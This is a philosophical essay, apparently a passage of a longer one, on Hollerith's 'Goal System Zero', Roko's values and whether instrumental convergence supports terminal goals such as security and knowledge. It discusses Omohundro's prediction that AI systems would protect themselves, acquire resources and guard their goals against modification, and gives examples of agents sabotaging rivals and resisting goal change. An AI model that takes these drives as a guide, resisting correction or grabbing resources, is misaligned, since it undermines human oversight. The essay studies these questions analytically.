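Roko's parting remark made it sound as if Hollerith was still defending what Roko had given up. The two had recommended similar goals, but "Invisible Frameworks" is mostly about Roko's reason for his goal, and Hollerith said his own reason was different.

### What carries over from the post

Roko wanted certain goals because nearly every agent would pursue them as means. If Hollerith meant it when he denied sharing this reason, his case doesn't depend on how many minds would press the free-energy button or on how much weight each mind gets.

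Hollerith probably did mean it. His answer to Robin Powell went straight from what nearly all agents do to what everyone should do, so readers had some excuse for treating him as Roko's ally. But his complaints about squandered potential and impermanent effects don't appeal to what other agents want.

Yudkowsky's point about frameworks applies to Hollerith, as it does to everyone, and Hollerith seems to have partly accepted it. In May 2009 he told dclayh that "a system of valuing things is a definition", and that he had defined one and given it his loyalty. This suggests he didn't expect every mind to agree.

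Hollerith still had a framework he didn't examine. He hoped his readers would see "something wrong" with an intelligent agent that held great-tasting beer as a terminal value. A brewer could ask him why a reliable supply of electricity is better. Hollerith could answer that electricity keeps the process going while beer leads to nothing further, but the brewer would have no reason to care about that unless he already shared Hollerith's interest in what lasts.

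Salamon and Rayhawk suggested that a reasonable way of extrapolating people's values could give extra weight to their less arbitrary preferences, such as whatever leads them to appreciate Go or the integers. This might lead more people to the sort of goal Salamon and Rayhawk thought Hollerith was after. But someone would first have to decide that less arbitrary preferences deserve the extra weight, and the brewer could object to that decision too.

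The charge of lost purpose is the most interesting one to apply to Hollerith. A reader, Ben Jones, asked whether Hollerith would really modify himself in a way that showed he valued the means of fun more than the ends. Hollerith said he sincerely would. He wasn't counting anything twice, and neither would an agent with only Roko's values.

So the charge depends on whether the things on his list make sense as ends. Knowledge does, since many people want to know how the universe began without planning to use the answer, and a utility function can score knowledge as easily as gold. Electricity is much harder to defend as an end. But a machine built to pursue knowledge would seek electricity anyway, as a means, so Hollerith could have dropped half his list without changing most of the machine's behaviour.

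Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile*, published on 29 January 2009, contains a better objection to this reduced version than anything in "Invisible Frameworks". He imagined an agent with every human value except concern for subjective experience, which would make genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He admitted he didn't quite know whether such an agent was possible, but thought a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be".

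Hollerith's machine could be much like that agent. It wants discoveries and gets them, so the example doesn't show that it has lost its purpose. The example raises the question of whether you want discoveries that nobody enjoys, which Hollerith and Yudkowsky answered differently. Most people would probably side with Yudkowsky, but someone who already cared only about lasting effects would have no reason to change their mind.

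### Carl's objections

Carl was almost certainly Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate about AI. A commenter on *Value is Fragile* addressed the Carl in that discussion as "Carl Shuman". Hollerith's replies to Carl are undated, but they mention the fragility of Yudkowsky's values, so he probably wrote them within days of that post.

One of Carl's objections was the one he had made to Roko about the pleasure-lover and the suffering-lover. He added that such agents may prefer less total capability. Suppose each has 10 units. A new energy source would raise the pleasure-lover to 12 units and the suffering-lover to 20, while sabotage would leave them with 8 and 2. If the outcome depends on the difference between their capabilities, the pleasure-lover compares 12 − 20 = −8 with 8 − 2 = 6 and chooses sabotage, although this leaves a total of 10 units instead of 32.

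This is a good objection to anyone who infers from convergence that capability is good wherever it occurs. Hollerith didn't infer that, but he did say that "everyone" should pursue the common instrumental values, and Carl's example shows how little support he could expect. The pleasure-lover would be glad to become more capable, but it would try to stop the suffering-lover from doing the same.

Carl's other objection is that nearly every agent has reason to avoid turning into a Goal System Zero agent. This would be a problem for Roko, whose rule would make avoiding this an end in itself.

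Hollerith replied that the same argument counts against CEV. This reply works only because supporters of CEV don't claim that nearly every agent would want it, and Hollerith likewise had to avoid making that claim about Goal System Zero. He did avoid it, if his denial that usefulness was his reason for supporting the system holds up.

Carl's premise is open to question. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, so it isn't irrational for failing to pursue a goal it has dropped.

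That seems right about an agent that just stops wanting gold. But Carl needed only the case of a machine that deliberately rewrites itself, and such a machine has to choose to do so while it still wants gold. If it expects to get 1,000 tons of gold by keeping its goal and 10 tons by changing it, keeping the goal scores higher under its current utility function.

In exceptional cases, an agent can better achieve its current goal by changing it. For example, a gold maximizer might have a 40% chance of winning a war for enough matter to make 100 tons of gold, an expected 40 tons. Its rival, a paperclip maximizer that can read its source code, offers peace if both rewrite themselves to split the matter equally between gold and paperclips. The gold maximizer should accept, because 50 tons is more than 40. But neither side would propose that both become Goal System Zero agents, because the matter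 would then go into computers and probes instead of gold or paperclips.

Hollerith also thought an agent's goals were more likely to drift into Goal System Zero than into CEV, but he gave no argument for this. One possible argument is that a random error is more likely to produce a goal with a short description. The chance of randomly producing a particular string of 20 binary digits is about one in a million, and for 40 digits about one in a trillion. Goal System Zero might have a shorter description than CEV, which needs a long one, but its designers would still have to define security and knowledge. An error could more easily produce a cruder goal, such as counting gold atoms.

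Even if he was right about the odds, we could infer little from them about which goal is better. Iron is more likely to rust than to become a bridge, but that doesn't make rust better. Hollerith seems to have seen this, because he asked Carl whether the fragility of Yudkowsky's values was supposed to be a reason for loyalty to them. It isn't, because fragility is only a reason to take care of something you already value. It matters a great deal to people who share Yudkowsky's values, but it gives no one else a reason to adopt them.

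### Hollerith's change of mind

In May 2009 Hollerith still described his commitment to Goal System Zero as strong and deep, and he was also thinking constructively about CEV. He suggested that the superintelligence could bring about what would have happened without it, with certain corrections. For example, if Joe suffers brain damage the day before the machine starts up, the machine should arrange things as Joe would have done without the injury, perhaps after reading Joe's online posts.

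Hollerith later wrote about "my period of loyalty to goal system zero", though the date is lost. He was responding to another commenter, Z.M., whose outlook reminded him of what had attracted him to the goal. Z.M. had written that someone with an open-ended idea of what is worth doing can't fail, only win to a greater or lesser degree. Hollerith summed this up as playing the game of life as well as you can, which included making sure that your reasoning wasn't serving some hidden agenda. It also allowed for rest, described as "keeping the ape happy".

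These attractions fit the emotional problem he said the goal had helped him with in 1992, and they have little to do with security or physics. Someone who wanted to cure as many diseases as possible, or to write ever better music, would have an equally open-ended project. Hollerith doesn't say in that comment why he gave up his loyalty, and no explicit explanation from him seems to survive.

He went on posting to LessWrong under the name RHollerith. In *All of RHollerith's Comments + Replies*, a collection of undated comments that was online in November 2025, he wrote that humanity was probably doomed. He would be "overjoyed" if all AI research went underground, though he thought this very unlikely. He thought thousands of researchers who could talk to each other were far more dangerous than small cells that couldn't publish. He hoped mostly for something like a group taking over the world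 and banning AI research. He had little hope for work on aligning AI, which he thought had made matters slightly worse so far because researchers had published ideas that people could use to build more capable systems.

Hollerith already distrusted publicity while he was loyal to Goal System Zero. He complained then that people advertised self-improving AI too much and that the movement around it had too much traction. He could also fear AI without abandoning the goal, because a believer in Goal System Zero should be as worried as anyone else if nobody knows how to give a machine the goal they intend.

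In a more revealing comment, RHollerith considered what would happen if people blindly copied an AI that another species had successfully built. If its makers had told it to serve the extrapolated values of the living members of "the species that created the AI", the copy would serve us, and he expected "a very good outcome here on Earth". In 2009, Hollerith objected to most of what Yudkowsky wanted for the far future, and he would have had trouble calling this outcome very good. RHollerith also now listed human extinction among the dire results of failure, though he had once written calmly that humans would become obsolete.

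Another commenter asked Hollerith whether an AI should improve its own goals. He called the idea contradictory, because the AI's goal system is "the single source of truth" about what counts as an improvement. The commenter replied that a goal system could include instructions for its own revision, such as "change yourself when you learn something good, and good things have quality X". It could, but what counted as good would still depend on the original instructions. Yudkowsky had made much the same point to Roko.

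### Does convergence support the goal anyway?

Hollerith had his own reasons for his goal, but someone else might still think that convergence is a good argument for it, since Hollerith himself listed the first steps that agents with different goals would share. Tim Tyler treated Goal System Zero, Roko's values and Omohundro's basic AI drives as much the same idea. But he left out turning means into ends, which he called "rather less sensible", and so kept only the prediction that agents with different goals will pursue similar means.

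Omohundro predicted that a chess program, a paperclip maximizer and a machine that maximizes a share price would all come to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. He meant this partly as a warning. Surgeons wash their hands before almost every kind of operation, so you can predict that a surgeon will do it without knowing what is wrong with the patient, but it doesn't follow that surgeons should wash their hands instead of operating.

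The predicted behavior is also more limited than what Hollerith wanted. A gold maximizer might make 100 grams a day by a known method and have a new method that is equally likely to yield 120 grams or 80. Testing the new method takes a day, during which the machine makes no gold. Afterward it will use whichever method is better, so its expected output is (120 + 100) / 2 = 110 grams a day. With 100 days left, testing gives an expected 99 × 110 = 10,890 grams, against 10,000 without the test. With five days left, testing gives 4 × 110 = 440 grams, against 500 without it, so the machine skips the test, whereas Hollerith's machine would seek the answer even on the last day.

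Yudkowsky made this point in *Value is Fragile* while discussing boredom. He thought most possible agents would explore for a while and then spend most of their time on the best thing they had found. Although nearly all of them want some knowledge, very few want it without limit.

Impatient agents want even less. Tyler described the early grab for resources as something like an attractor for agents with long-term goals, and said that an agent could escape it by discounting later results, or giving them less weight. Suppose a machine can double its gold by waiting a year but values next year's gold at 40% of today's. Waiting is worth 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times as much to the machine as taking the gold now, so it doesn't wait. The doubling agents described earlier behaved alike only because both were willing to wait.

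One reader in Tyler's discussion suggested how an agent could come to value power as an end in itself. As the agent becomes part of a community, it gives more weight to other members' goals and less to its own, so it might eventually rewrite its utility function to seek the power to achieve any goal. This is a reasonable policy for a treasurer whose members haven't yet decided what to buy, but a treasurer who values only the size of the fund will never let them spend it.

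The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts that many goals share the same means, but denies that intelligence pushes agents towards the same ends. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any terminal goal. He thinks we underestimate how much minds can differ because we judge by the differences between people, whose minds are all similar compared with the full range of possible minds. A very intelligent paperclip maximizer could therefore understand Goal System Zero perfectly and go on making paperclips.

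A reader of "Invisible Frameworks" had predicted the opposite for conscious machines. He thought such a machine would see that its goals were arbitrary, much as a Buddhist sage does in meditation, and end up with something like Hollerith's goal. Some minds might, but a machine that lost interest in every arbitrary goal might lose interest in physics too, and it would need some further preference to send out probes.

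There is also a dispute about how much convergence to expect. In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found a bias towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and keeping more options open for later. He didn't find a general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. People won't give machines random desires, so the machines we build could converge more than Gallow's agents. Still, his results give Hollerith's list of opening moves weaker support than Hollerith assumed, and the bias towards keeping one's desires supports Carl.

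Natural selection might produce convergence even if reasoning doesn't. The EA Forum post *There is only one goal or drive* argues that any organism that doesn't put survival first will disappear before it achieves anything else, and that the same must hold for AI. On this view, self-perpetuation is the closest thing to a final goal that anything has, and other goals last only if they contribute to it.

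This argument suits the security half of Goal System Zero better than the knowledge half. Suppose some machines use all their resources to copy themselves and double each round, while others devote 1% to cosmology and multiply by 1.98. If they start out equal in number, the pure copiers will outnumber the cosmologists by about 23,000 to one after 1,000 rounds. Cosmology would survive only if it helped with copying more than the resources it used would have. Selection would therefore remove the research that Hollerith wanted for its own sake.

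Selection also doesn't favour a machine that values survival for its own sake over one that pursues it as a means to another goal. A gold maximizer that copies itself as fast as possible until it is safe will do just as well in the meantime. And if a purely self-copying machine did win, that would show only that it was good at lasting, as some viruses are.

The closest thing to Hollerith's proposal from an AI company came from Elon Musk, who launched xAI in July 2023 with a plan to make an AI that was as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He expected such a machine to leave humanity alone because we are more interesting than our absence would be. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that month that he felt some affection for the plan but that it wouldn't work, because nobody knew how to give an AI a chosen goal reliably, curiosity included. He added that it would be bad if it did work,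 because being interesting is poor protection. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, for example, and the flies seldom fare well. Musk was counting on curiosity to keep people safe, which Hollerith had not promised in 2009.
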